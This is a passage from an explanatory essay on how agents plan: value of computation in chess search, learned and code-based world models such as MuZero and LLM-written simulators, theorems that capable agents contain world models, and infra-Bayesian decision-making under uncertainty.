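UCT's rule for choosing which move to sample next doesn't calculate this value. The rule comes from the slot-machine problem, where every pull costs or earns money, so in Demski's terms UCT uses a rule made for control to do selection. It may sample a move thousands of times when that move is already clearly best, even though only the final choice counts.

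Calculating the value of computation also takes time, and a program that always first calculated whether that calculation was worthwhile would never start. Russell and Wefald therefore considered one step of computation at a time. This can make a program stop too early. Suppose B trails A by 0.15, and two independent checks would each raise or lower B's value by 0.1 with equal probability. Neither check alone can change the choice. But there is a 1/4 chance that both raise B's value, putting it 0.05 ahead, so doing both has an expected benefit of 0.0125.

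Stockfish uses a simpler measure of whether more searching may help, based on how often its preferred move has changed. In an example from *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (Ben_West, 2026), the program's choice changes at the 16th round of deepening and changes back at the 18th. These changes make it extend its search, and it stops at the 20th round after the choice has stayed the same for three rounds.

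West's essay is mainly about people who fear that some consideration they have missed would reverse their decisions. He uses a general result from probability theory to limit that risk. Let v be the estimated advantage of the preferred action, and let R be the expected squared change in that estimate if the agent kept thinking forever. The chance that unlimited thought would reverse the preference is at most

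1 / (1 + v²/R).

If R is 0.01, the limit is 1/5 when v is 0.2 and 1/10 when v is 0.3. The result assumes that the agent can't predict whether more thought will raise or lower its estimate, since if it could, it should already have adjusted the estimate.

The agent still has to estimate R, usually from how much its estimate has moved so far. Pedro Afonso objected in a comment that this works in chess because programmers have tuned their programs on huge numbers of similar positions, and that nobody can assume the same of the future in general. West accepted that the estimate of R depends on such experience, though the formula doesn't. Even in chess, a steady score can be wrong, as in some fortresses.

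The limit also doesn't account for how much a reversal would matter. A 20% chance of switching between two nearly equal moves may not justify another second, while a 1% chance of discovering a forced checkmate may justify several minutes.

### Chess without explicit search

A chess program can also choose a move without searching. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, on positions from 10 million human games. The network had 270 million parameters. It learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after each legal move, and it played the move with the highest prediction. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

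Stockfish searched to produce the training data, so most of the computation happened before the game. The result therefore doesn't show that strong chess needs no search. The network also receives only the current position as input, so it can't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

A network may also look ahead internally without running a model of the rules. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied the network that chooses moves for Leela Chess Zero. They trained a simple program to read the network's internal calculations, and it identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in a selected set of tactical positions. They also found that altering the calculations for the square of a future move often changed the network's choice of its next move much more than altering those for other squares, so the network was using information about the future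 move.

In 2025, Cruz extended this work and found signs that the same network uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. These experiments give good evidence of some look-ahead in a network that nobody programmed to search, but they don't show that it does anything as thorough as minimax. A network like this also does the same amount of calculation for every position, so it can't do more for a difficult one unless a search runs it again.

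### How people simulate an unfamiliar game

People seem to use short simulations when they judge a game they have never played. In *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) asked 484 participants about 121 variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules. Some estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw, while others rated how much fun the game would be. Participants had to think for at least a minute and could place pieces on a practice board.

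Zhang and colleagues compared the estimates with those of a model that simulates 20 partial games for each judgment. Both simulated players prefer squares that are near the centre, extend their own rows or block the opponent's. Making a row of three adds 2^3 = 8 points to a move's score, while blocking one adds 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so the players favour attack slightly over defence. They choose partly at random and look at most one step ahead. Each simulation stops after a random number of moves and counts as a draw if nobody has won.

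The model's predictions, averaged over 20 simulated participants, accounted for 86% of the variation between games in the results people expected. Models with random players fitted less well, and so did two that searched more deeply, including Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 steps per move. The deeper searches gave overconfident predictions of who would win. People also seem to simulate very little, since almost nobody cleared their practice board and started again more than five times.

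Simulating 20 complete games is enough to notice that a game heavily favours the first player. If each game could only be won or lost, the estimated chance of winning would typically be off by up to 0.11. Choosing between two chess moves takes much more precision. A player would need around 2,500 rollouts to estimate a move's chance of winning to within about 0.01.

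## Planning with a simplified or learned model

The people who judged unfamiliar variants of tic-tac-toe knew the rules, but outside games an agent often has no exact T. A robot that has never pushed a particular cart has to estimate from a few tries how it will roll. In other cases the equations are known but take too long to solve. Engineers can calculate the airflow around a drone in detail, but the drone has to react before such a calculation would finish. Both the robot and the drone have to plan with a model that is wrong in places.

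### How errors accumulate

If a model predicts each step of a simulation correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, it predicts all H steps correctly with probability p^H.

| Accuracy per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 50 steps right | All of 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

In practice, a model's errors are rarely independent. Some do no harm, such as a misplaced pawn far from where the game is decided. Others lead to more errors, because they put the simulation in a state unlike any the model learned from.

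Searching also tends to select plans whose chances the model overestimates. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that would each actually win half the time, and its model's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The plan with the highest estimate will then appear to win about 75% of the time.

The *simulation lemma* limits how much damage one-step errors can do. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved a version of it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states, for any state and action. If an action really succeeds with probability 0.7 and the model gives 0.6, for example, the error is 0.1. Suppose the agent earns between 0 and 1 point at each of H steps, and the model is right about the points but not about the next states. For any policy, the model's estimate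 of the total is then wrong by at most

ε × H(H − 1)/2.

An error at the first step can affect the H − 1 rewards that follow it, an error at the second can affect H − 2, and so on. Adding these numbers and multiplying by ε gives the bound. With ε = 0.01, the estimate can be off by up to 0.45 points out of 10 over ten steps, 12.25 out of 50 over fifty steps, and 49.5 out of 100 over a hundred.

If a model's estimate of each plan's value is off by at most some amount, an agent that follows the plan with the highest estimate can lose up to twice that amount, because the estimate may be too high for that plan and too low for the best one.

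If the agent instead discounts later rewards by γ per step and plans without a fixed end, the bound becomes γε/(1 − γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 points out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

Many agents plan again after every action. Each new simulation starts from the state the agent observes, so the model's errors don't carry over from one plan to the next. They can still build up within a plan, and the agent may choose a bad action because the model wrongly predicts what will happen 50 steps later.

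### Why a shorter horizon can give better plans

One remedy is to plan fewer steps ahead. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and collect 2 points, or go through one of 20 doors. Each trip through any door has a 10% chance of leading to a 10-point prize five steps later, so a door is worth 1 point on average. The agent doesn't know these odds and has tried each door once.

There is an 88% chance that at least one of those tries found a prize. If one did, a model built from the observed frequencies predicts that the door used in that try always leads to 10 points. An agent that plans five steps ahead goes through that door and gets 1 point on average, while an agent that plans only four steps ahead never considers the prize, so it stays and collects 2 points.

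After a thousand tries of each door, the model would have roughly the right odds, so the longer horizon would no longer do harm. If one door really led to the prize half the time, only the agent with the longer horizon would have a reason to use it.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied how far ahead an agent should plan when its model is inaccurate, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent plans with a smaller discount factor than the one used to evaluate it, which shortens its planning horizon by giving distant rewards less weight. They derive an upper bound on the agent's loss that has two parts. The part due to neglecting later rewards shrinks as the horizon grows. The part due to errors in the estimated model grows with the horizon but shrinks as the agent collects more data. In their experiments on small, randomly generated problems, the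 best horizon was short when data was scarce and lengthened with more data.

They compare the effect to overfitting, where a formula with too many adjustable parameters fits the noise in its data. Ignoring ties, an agent that cares only about its next reward has one best policy, whatever the transition probabilities are. As it gives later rewards more weight, more policies could be best under some set of transition probabilities, so the agent has more chances to choose one that looks best only because of errors in its model.

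### What a model can leave out

A model can also help by leaving out details that don't affect the choice. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a weather model captures only the properties of the atmosphere that matter for the forecast. A planner needs to know which properties matter for its decisions.

Grimm and colleagues gave one answer in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They start from a set of policies and a set of functions v, each of which gives every state a value. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment for these sets if, for every state, policy and function in them, it gives the right average of

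r + γ v(s′),

where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. The model doesn't have to predict s′ correctly.

For example, suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the value function v assigns 10 to A and 0 to B. A model that always predicts state C, which v values at 5, is value equivalent for this v if it also predicts the reward correctly. Its prediction of the next state is always wrong, but the agent loses nothing by using it because the expected value is still correct. If the agent's goals change so that A is worth 0, B is worth 2 and C is still worth 5, the model is misleading because it predicts a value of 5 when the true expected value is 1.

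A model therefore needs less detail if the agent uses it for fewer purposes. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) state in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the weakest condition of this type that still guarantees optimal planning is that the model gives the right long-run value for every deterministic policy. In the game with 1,024 possible opponents, by contrast, the agent could have used a model that gave only the total score for each pair of its own moves.

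### MuZero

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, is the best-known example of such a model. It uses the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but it learns its own substitute for the rules. The substitute has three parts, all of them neural networks:

1. The representation function turns the current position into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
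3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns an estimate of its value and a probability for each move.

To train these networks, MuZero takes a stretch of a real game and runs its model through the moves played. It adjusts all three networks so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, and it trains the values and move probabilities much as AlphaZero does. It never compares a hidden state with the board, so the hidden state need not record where the pieces stand. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi.

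He and colleagues tested how well such a model predicts the results of different policies. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the video game Breakout. They then ran the same sequences of actions in the learned model and in the real environment, and compared the total rewards.

MuZero's learned model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies reliably, and its evaluations got worse the more a policy differed from those that had produced its training data. This limits how much planning can improve on the current policy, because search looks for actions that policy would not have taken. MuZero's search partly avoids the problem by running most of its simulations on moves to which the policy network gives high probability, since the model is more accurate for those moves.

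Planning still helped in all three environments, where agents that searched did much better than agents that followed their policy network directly. However, He and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may come from the network that estimates values at the end of each simulated line. They also cite an earlier study in which search only slightly improved a fully trained MuZero on most problems. They suspect that the model's main benefit may be to make the policy and value networks more powerful, much as extra layers would.

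### People planning with simplified maps

People also seem to leave out details that won't change their plans. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), Ho and colleagues asked participants to find their way through small mazes with several obstacles, then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle.

Ho and colleagues propose that people choose a simplified map c with the highest value of

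U(c) − C(c),

where U(c) is how well a plan made with map c works in the real maze, and C(c) is the mental cost of the map, which rises with each obstacle it includes. Suppose a plan that ignores every obstacle takes 20 steps, because the person runs into a wall and has to go back. Including one obstacle in the map reduces this to 12 steps, and including a second reduces it to 11.5. If each obstacle costs as much as one step, the three maps score −20, −13 and −13.5. The person should remember one obstacle and ignore the other, although it is just as real and would make the plan slightly better.

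Participants' ratings followed this pattern. Ho and colleagues also tested how well people remembered the obstacles. In another version of the experiment, they hid the obstacles and recorded which ones people uncovered with the mouse while planning. The theory helped predict these results even after the researchers accounted for simpler explanations, such as how close an obstacle was to the path.

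However, calculating U(c) for every possible map would take far more work than planning once with the complete map. The theory describes which details people keep but doesn't explain how they find them with so little computation.

### Programs that write a simulator

A language model can turn written rules into code. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* with ten games, five of which had hidden information. The team invented four of the ten so that the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not have seen their code during training.

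Gemini received the rules in English and records of five games. It then wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes their results and recognizes the end of the game. Automatic tests compared the program's predictions with the recorded games. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and revised the code. This continued until every test passed or Gemini had made 500 attempts.

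Monte Carlo tree search then chose moves by running the finished program. Lehrach and colleagues compared this agent with three others: Gemini choosing moves directly from the same information, the same search using the game's true code, and an agent that moved at random. The table gives the results against the first two in the five games without hidden information, with 200 games for each pairing. The team measured accuracy on positions it had not used to write the code.

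| Game | Accuracy of the code | Wins, draws and losses against Gemini | Games Gemini forfeited | Wins, draws and losses against search with the true code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5–195–0 | 0 | 0–200–0 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 182–1–17 | 0 | 125–0–75 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–0–103 |
| Chess variant (new) | 100% | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–73–60 |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–0–185 |

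Gemini forfeited whenever it failed to make a legal move in time. Its losses at backgammon and the chess variant therefore mainly show that it couldn't follow the rules without the code. The results for Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence that searching with the code leads to stronger play.

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that neither search agent clearly beat the other in any of these games, but their figures show that one did in backgammon. The cause is unclear, though backgammon is also the only one of the five games for which the code was not completely accurate.

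Games with hidden information, such as card games, need one more function because the agent doesn't know the position it is searching from. Gemini wrote a function that generates a complete history of the game, including the deal and the opponent's moves, consistent with everything the agent has seen. The tests replay this history to check that it produces the same observations. In three-card poker with a jack, queen and king, an agent holding the king would sometimes search as if the opponent held the queen and sometimes the jack. It combines the results because it has to choose the same move in both cases.

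This worked well for three of the five games. In gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure, the code still predicted only about three-quarters of the test transitions correctly after 500 attempts. The agent beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games, and the agent itself forfeited 94% of its games against the agent with the true code. In Hand of War, a newly invented game, the agent lost more games than it won, even against an opponent that moved at random.

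In a harder version, the game records contained only what one player had seen, so no test could compare the program's hidden states with the real ones. The program was less accurate, but the agent still matched or beat Gemini in most of the games.

The programs supply T but not π. When they fill in the hidden part of a game, they treat every legal move by the other players as equally likely. The tests check only whether a history is possible, not how likely it is, so a program can pass them without treating a large bet in poker as evidence of a strong hand. When the search plays simulated games to the end, it also uses random moves for every player. The search can still find strong replies, as in ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, but the agent learns nothing about its particular opponent.

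### A model that passes every test and still loses

According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), a search program can use this kind of code without further training if the code implements the rules correctly. Tests on a sample of games can't guarantee that it does.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a board game designed for the purpose. If a game reaches its move limit, the player with more material wins. This rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between players that search. A language model given all the rules except this one wrote code that passed every test on random games and was right about at least 98% of the positions that a search visited.

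An agent missing one rule scored 40.4% over 4,800 games against an agent with the correct rules. Two agents with the correct rules scored about 50% against each other. The missing rule lowered the agent's score by about nine percentage points, although it hardly changes an average over all positions.

If a rule matters in a fraction q of random games, a test on N such games misses it with probability (1 − q)^N. For q = 2.5%, this probability is 88% with five games and 8% with 100 games. For a rule that matters in only one random game in a thousand, the probability is still 90% with 100 games. The expected harm is this probability multiplied by the harm of playing without the rule.

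In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the language model translated the rules it received into code but never worked out the missing one, even when given more examples, including some chosen to reveal it. He suggests completing the written rules and testing the code on games between strong players. In a second game, with hidden information, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks on random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

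That planner used the true rules, which an agent learning a new game doesn't have. Aguilar Martín also built both games to make the tests fail, and found no such gap in small games with complete written rules. The experiments show that the problem can occur but don't measure how common it is.

### Language models as simulators

A language model can also predict what will happen without writing code. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trains one to simulate seven kinds of computer environment, including a command line, a web browser and an Android phone. The model receives the history so far and the agent's next action, then writes the text the computer would show in response or, for a phone, a description of the next screen.

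The team trained the model on over 10 million recorded interactions. They report that it predicts better than leading general-purpose language models on their own benchmark, which grades each prediction against the real computer's response.

The model is used mainly to train other agents rather than to plan before each action. A user can ask it to simulate situations that rarely occur on a real computer, such as a disk filling up halfway through an installation. The team reports that agents trained partly in simulation did better than agents trained only in real environments. Agents can benefit from this practice even if some of the model's predictions are wrong, as long as the habits they learn also work on a real computer.

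Errors matter more in planning. When a simulated command deletes a file, a language model's predictions must still reflect the deletion 50 commands later, without the separate record of the disk that a Python program would have. Each prediction can also introduce a new error, which does not happen in a program that implements the rules correctly, however long it runs.

### Whether a capable agent must contain a model

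Zhu notes that some researchers think even a policy implicitly contains a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*, showing that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent about its choices can work out how the agent's environment behaves.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
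2. The probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes.
3. The agent accepts goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
4. For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

To find P, the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the questioner offers the agent two ways to succeed. Over 20 attempts at the action, either at most k must lead to s′, or more than k must. The agent's first action reveals its choice. If P is 0.35, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards. The questioner can infer from this switch that P is about a third.

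For an agent that meets the assumptions, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 for goals of 51 stages and 0.01 for goals of 5,001 stages. An agent with δ = 0.9, which succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, would need goals about nine times as long to get the same bound. For a rare event with P = 0.01, and δ again 0.1, the bound at 51 stages is 0.021. This is about twice the event's probability, so the agent may have almost no information about how likely the event is.

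Few agents meet the fourth assumption. Richens and colleagues tested a weaker condition in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals but did well on average. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank with longer goals at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at reaching states in a single step without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

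### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, an agent could choose between the two options by coin toss every time and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomize. Each goal needs to offer only two specific sequences of events, whereas the original proof combined a great many.

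Surprisingly, Cifuentes's theorem still holds if the agent can't see the true state, even though it might see the same thing everywhere. This is because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent only has to know at the beginning which option is more likely to succeed. After its first action, it can move completely at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, because there is no time limit. It may succeed without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can see, it would not need to know the hidden transition probabilities, and that a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

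Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead asks the agent to bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and requires only a low average loss over many tests. The guarantee for fully visible environments is therefore weaker. Longer goals reduce the error only to a level set by the agent's average loss, whereas under the assumptions of Richens and colleagues it can approach zero.

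Nayebi proves that a successful agent needs a memory when part of the state is hidden. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a light will come on with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent that remembers only the last observation has to bet the same way on the light in both cases. If the two histories are equally common, it wins half its bets, while an agent that remembers which history occurred wins 90%.

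Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities, since an agent makes the same bet whether the light comes on 60% or 90% of the time. The questioner can instead ask the agent to choose between betting on the light and entering a lottery with known odds, and then vary those odds. The odds at which the agent switches reveal its estimate. Nayebi also stresses that an agent need not make distinctions that the tests never require.

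### A recoverable model without any simulation

These theorems apply to chess only under special conditions, such as when Black always follows the same policy and a new game begins whenever one ends. The transition probabilities then include Black's replies. If White could steer these games through any achievable sequence of positions nearly as often as possible, its choices would reveal how Black plays.

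White can avoid losing without this knowledge. The program that solved checkers gets at least a draw against every opponent, yet it contains no information about any of them. The theorems apply to agents that can achieve many different goals in one environment, but a player that only pursues the best result may have only one goal.

The theorems also don't show that the agent runs its model. An agent could use a giant table that lists the right action for every history and every goal. The questioner could recover the transition probabilities from this table, even though the agent only looks up answers and never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Filling in the table may still have required a lot of simulation, just as Stockfish searched millions of positions to train the chess network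 that plays without searching.

To show that an agent looks ahead, researchers have to examine how it computes its choices, as Jenner and colleagues did in their experiments on Leela's network.

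## Planning when no available model is right

More data improves a learned model only if at least one of the agent's hypotheses is close to the truth. The agent that mistook an alternating pattern for coin tosses had no such hypothesis. Realizability, the condition that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, fails for almost any agent in the physical world, because that world is too complicated to describe exactly and usually contains the agent itself.

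### Growing more certain of something false

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives a case in which the errors never stop. An agent watches a series of coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed chance of heads, and that every value of this chance is equally likely at the start. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule then gives the next flip a probability of heads of

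(h + 1) / (n + 2).

In fact, the flips come in runs that double in length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails.

| Run just finished | Heads so far | Flips so far | Agent's probability of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 5 | 7 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 | 15 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 | 31 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 21 | 63 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

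Each time a run ends, the agent is left favouring the wrong side, and it takes longer to correct itself than it did the time before. If it always bets on the side it thinks is more likely, it loses about 346 of the first 1,023 bets and keeps losing about a third forever. Someone who always bets that the last flip will repeat loses at most ten of those 1,023.

The agent also becomes more confident. After 1,023 flips, it is about 95% sure that the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.30 and 0.36. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, and the agent is then about 95% sure that the chance lies between 0.65 and 0.69, a narrower range.

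A false assumption can also be fairly harmless. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the agent's estimate approaches 1/2, which Gelb considers a reasonable approximation. But the agent cannot know in advance whether its error will be harmless. Adding "runs that double in length" to its list would handle that pattern, but not others missing from the list.

A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that an agent must be able to compute a hypothesis to learn it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can tell which function it is by asking about one network of n points in which every pair is connected. The first function returns n and the second returns 1. Someone replied that the example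 works but that such cases are contrived. They argued that nobody is likely to find a list of hypotheses that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn from, and that includes an exact description of the universe.

Doing well on every hypothesis on the list also doesn't guarantee doing well in environments outside it. The post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which an agent has one good action and one bad action. Under all its hypotheses, the odds of each observation depend only on the latest action. The agent takes the bad action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks. Under any of its hypotheses, either the pattern soon breaks or the agent loses almost nothing, so its policy does well on all of them. But in an environment where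 the observations always alternate, it takes the bad action forever.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concedes that this policy is contrived, and then considers an agent that follows the best policy for its prior. This agent can still fail. Suppose its observations repeatedly promise, in Morse code, a large reward if it takes the bad action for a while. If its prior gives much more weight to true messages than to false ones, it can act on one false promise after another for a substantial part of its life. A better prior may prevent this. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a predictor which considers all computable sequences, and gives simpler ones more weight, learns that every second bit is the same, even if the bits in between follow no computable pattern. When the post appeared, it was still unknown whether the predictor would also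 learn the odds if every second bit were random.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0. A Bayesian who adopts this hypothesis still has to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, while an infra-Bayesian can leave those bits unspecified, even if no program could compute them.

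The agent chooses its action in three steps:

1. It represents each hypothesis as a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that agrees with the hypothesis. For the even-numbered bits, the set includes every distribution that makes them all 0, whatever it predicts for the others.
2. It scores each action under each hypothesis by the lowest expected result that any distribution in the set gives.
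3. It gives each hypothesis a weight, as a Bayesian would, adds up the weighted scores, and takes the action with the highest total.

If C_i is the credal set of hypothesis i and w_i is its weight, the score of action a is

sum over i of w_i × ( min over μ in C_i of E_μ[result of a] ).

The agent therefore uses averages where it has reasons for its probabilities, and the worst case where it has none.

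*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the second step with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the first urn more than the same bet on the second, and likewise for black. No single probability explains this, because the red and black bets on the second urn would have to be worth $100 in total, so they couldn't both be worth less than $50. If people instead think the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6 and value each bet by its worst case, each bet on the second urn is worth $40, compared with $50 on the first.

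Credal sets are always convex, which means that any average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Including these averages doesn't change the worst-case expected result, because the expected result under an average of two distributions can't be lower than under the worse of the two.

### Minimax as planning with a set of models

A chess player's knowledge has this form. The hypothesis "the pieces move according to the rules, and Black may make any legal reply" fixes T, the function that gives the result of each move, and leaves Black's policy π free. For each policy White might follow, the hypothesis's credal set contains the distributions over games that Black's possible policies would produce.

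The worst policy in this set makes the most damaging reply at every turn, so White's best choice is the minimax move. The same calculation guaranteed the agent 3 points in the small game with 1,024 possible opponents.

Using minimax therefore doesn't require predicting that Black will play perfectly. Kosoy notes that planning with a credal set has the same mathematical structure as a zero-sum game, but that the "opponent" may be just a way of representing uncertainty. The equivalence also holds over many steps. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out that a Markov decision process with a set of possible next-state distributions for each action is equivalent to a two-player game in which the other player chooses the distribution from that set.

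If White narrows the set to one policy, minimax becomes planning with a full emulation. Most useful cases lie between these extremes. In the earlier example, White chooses between the solid move A, which wins half the time, and the trap B, which wins with probability 0.2 + 0.7e, where e is the probability that Black errs.

| What White knows about e | B's guaranteed chance of winning | White's choice |
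|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | A |
| Between 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.41 | A |
| Between 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.55 | B |

White's choice depends only on the lower end of the range, and White sets the trap if that value is above 3/7. A Bayesian who considered every value between 0.3 and 0.6 equally likely would use the average, 0.45, expect B to win 51.5% of the time, and play it. Compared with playing B, the infra-Bayesian's caution raises the chance of winning by nine percentage points if e is really 0.3 and lowers it by twelve if e is 0.6.

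The weights in the third step keep the agent from assuming the worst about everything. Suppose White gives weight w to the hypothesis that e is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the rest to the hypothesis that anything is possible. B's score is then 0.55w + 0.2(1 − w), which is higher than 0.5 if w is greater than 6/7. White will therefore set the trap even if it gives some weight, below 1/7, to the possibility that it knows nothing about Black. Pure minimax over everything White considers possible would rule B out. The restricted Nash response described earlier is a special case of this rule in which one hypothesis contains a single model of the opponent and the other allows every reply.

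### Learning without abandoning the plan

The agent must also revise its credal sets as it learns. Kosoy explains in the AXRP interview that the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a set, can make an agent depart from its own plan.

Suppose Black is either the careful player from earlier, who errs 10% of the time, or the careless one, who errs 70% of the time, and White has no basis for saying how likely each is. The choice between A and B comes up in half of the games against the careless player and a tenth of those against the careful one. When it doesn't come up, White wins 80% of games against either player. White's overall chances of winning are as follows.

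| White's plan | Against the careless player | Against the careful player | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A if the choice comes up | 0.650 | 0.770 | 0.650 |
| Play B if the choice comes up | 0.745 | 0.747 | 0.745 |

Before the game, B is the better plan. Once the choice comes up, White updates by Bayes' rule and no longer counts the games in which it doesn't. B then wins 69% of the time against the careless player but only 27% against the careful one, and White switches to A because of that worst case.

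Infra-Bayesian updating keeps a record of the possibilities that didn't happen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements a version in which each distribution has a scale and an offset. The less likely the observation was under a distribution, the more that distribution's scale shrinks. Its offset grows by the expected result from the possibilities the observation ruled out.

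In the example, the careless player gets a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The careful player gets a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. White scores B as the lower of 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.4 = 0.745 and 0.1 × 0.27 + 0.72 = 0.747, so B again scores 0.745. A scores 0.65, so White carries out its plan. If every credal set contains just one distribution, the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

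### What the guarantees promise

Regret usually measures how much less an agent earns than the best policy for the true environment. Infra-Bayesian regret uses a lower standard. If G is the best result per round that any action guarantees under a true hypothesis, the regret after T rounds is

T × G − (the agent's expected total),

taken for the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. If White's hypothesis is that e is between 0.5 and 0.6, G is 0.55, even if e happens to be 0.6 and B actually wins 62% of the time.

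This standard is weaker partly out of necessity. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem about problems in which the environment can choose from a set at every step. In some of these problems, the agent's regret relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight has to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If Black always errs 55% of the time, the hypotheses "between 0.3 and 0.6" and "between 0.5 and 0.6" are both true, with guarantees of 0.50 and 0.55 respectively. An agent with low regret on both must average close to 0.55 or better. Appel and Kosoy conclude that such agents take advantage of environments that aren't hostile, at least as far as their best true hypothesis allows.

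Kosoy proved that regret can grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that means 0.1 points per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The proof makes four assumptions:

1. Each credal set restricts only the average outcome of an action.
2. It does so through equations, such as "these two averages add up to 0.8", and not through inequalities.
3. The reward changes at a limited rate with the outcome and is a convex function of it.
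4. A limited number of unknown quantities describes all the hypotheses, and they enter the equations linearly.

In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent sets a city's traffic lights once a day. The residents of one district take a steady average number of leisure trips but split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The agent can learn an equation for the average total, and it plans for the worst split.

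The second assumption is hard to drop. Kosoy constructs a family of problems with a continuous range of actions in which, in the limiting case, each hypothesis is an inequality. In 11 dimensions, regret grows at least as fast as the number of rounds to the power of 0.8, and the exponent approaches 1 as the number of dimensions increases. White's range for e is also an inequality, but White has only two moves. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that an agent with finitely many actions can learn hypotheses of this kind by taking the action with the best average so far and trying the others less and less often.

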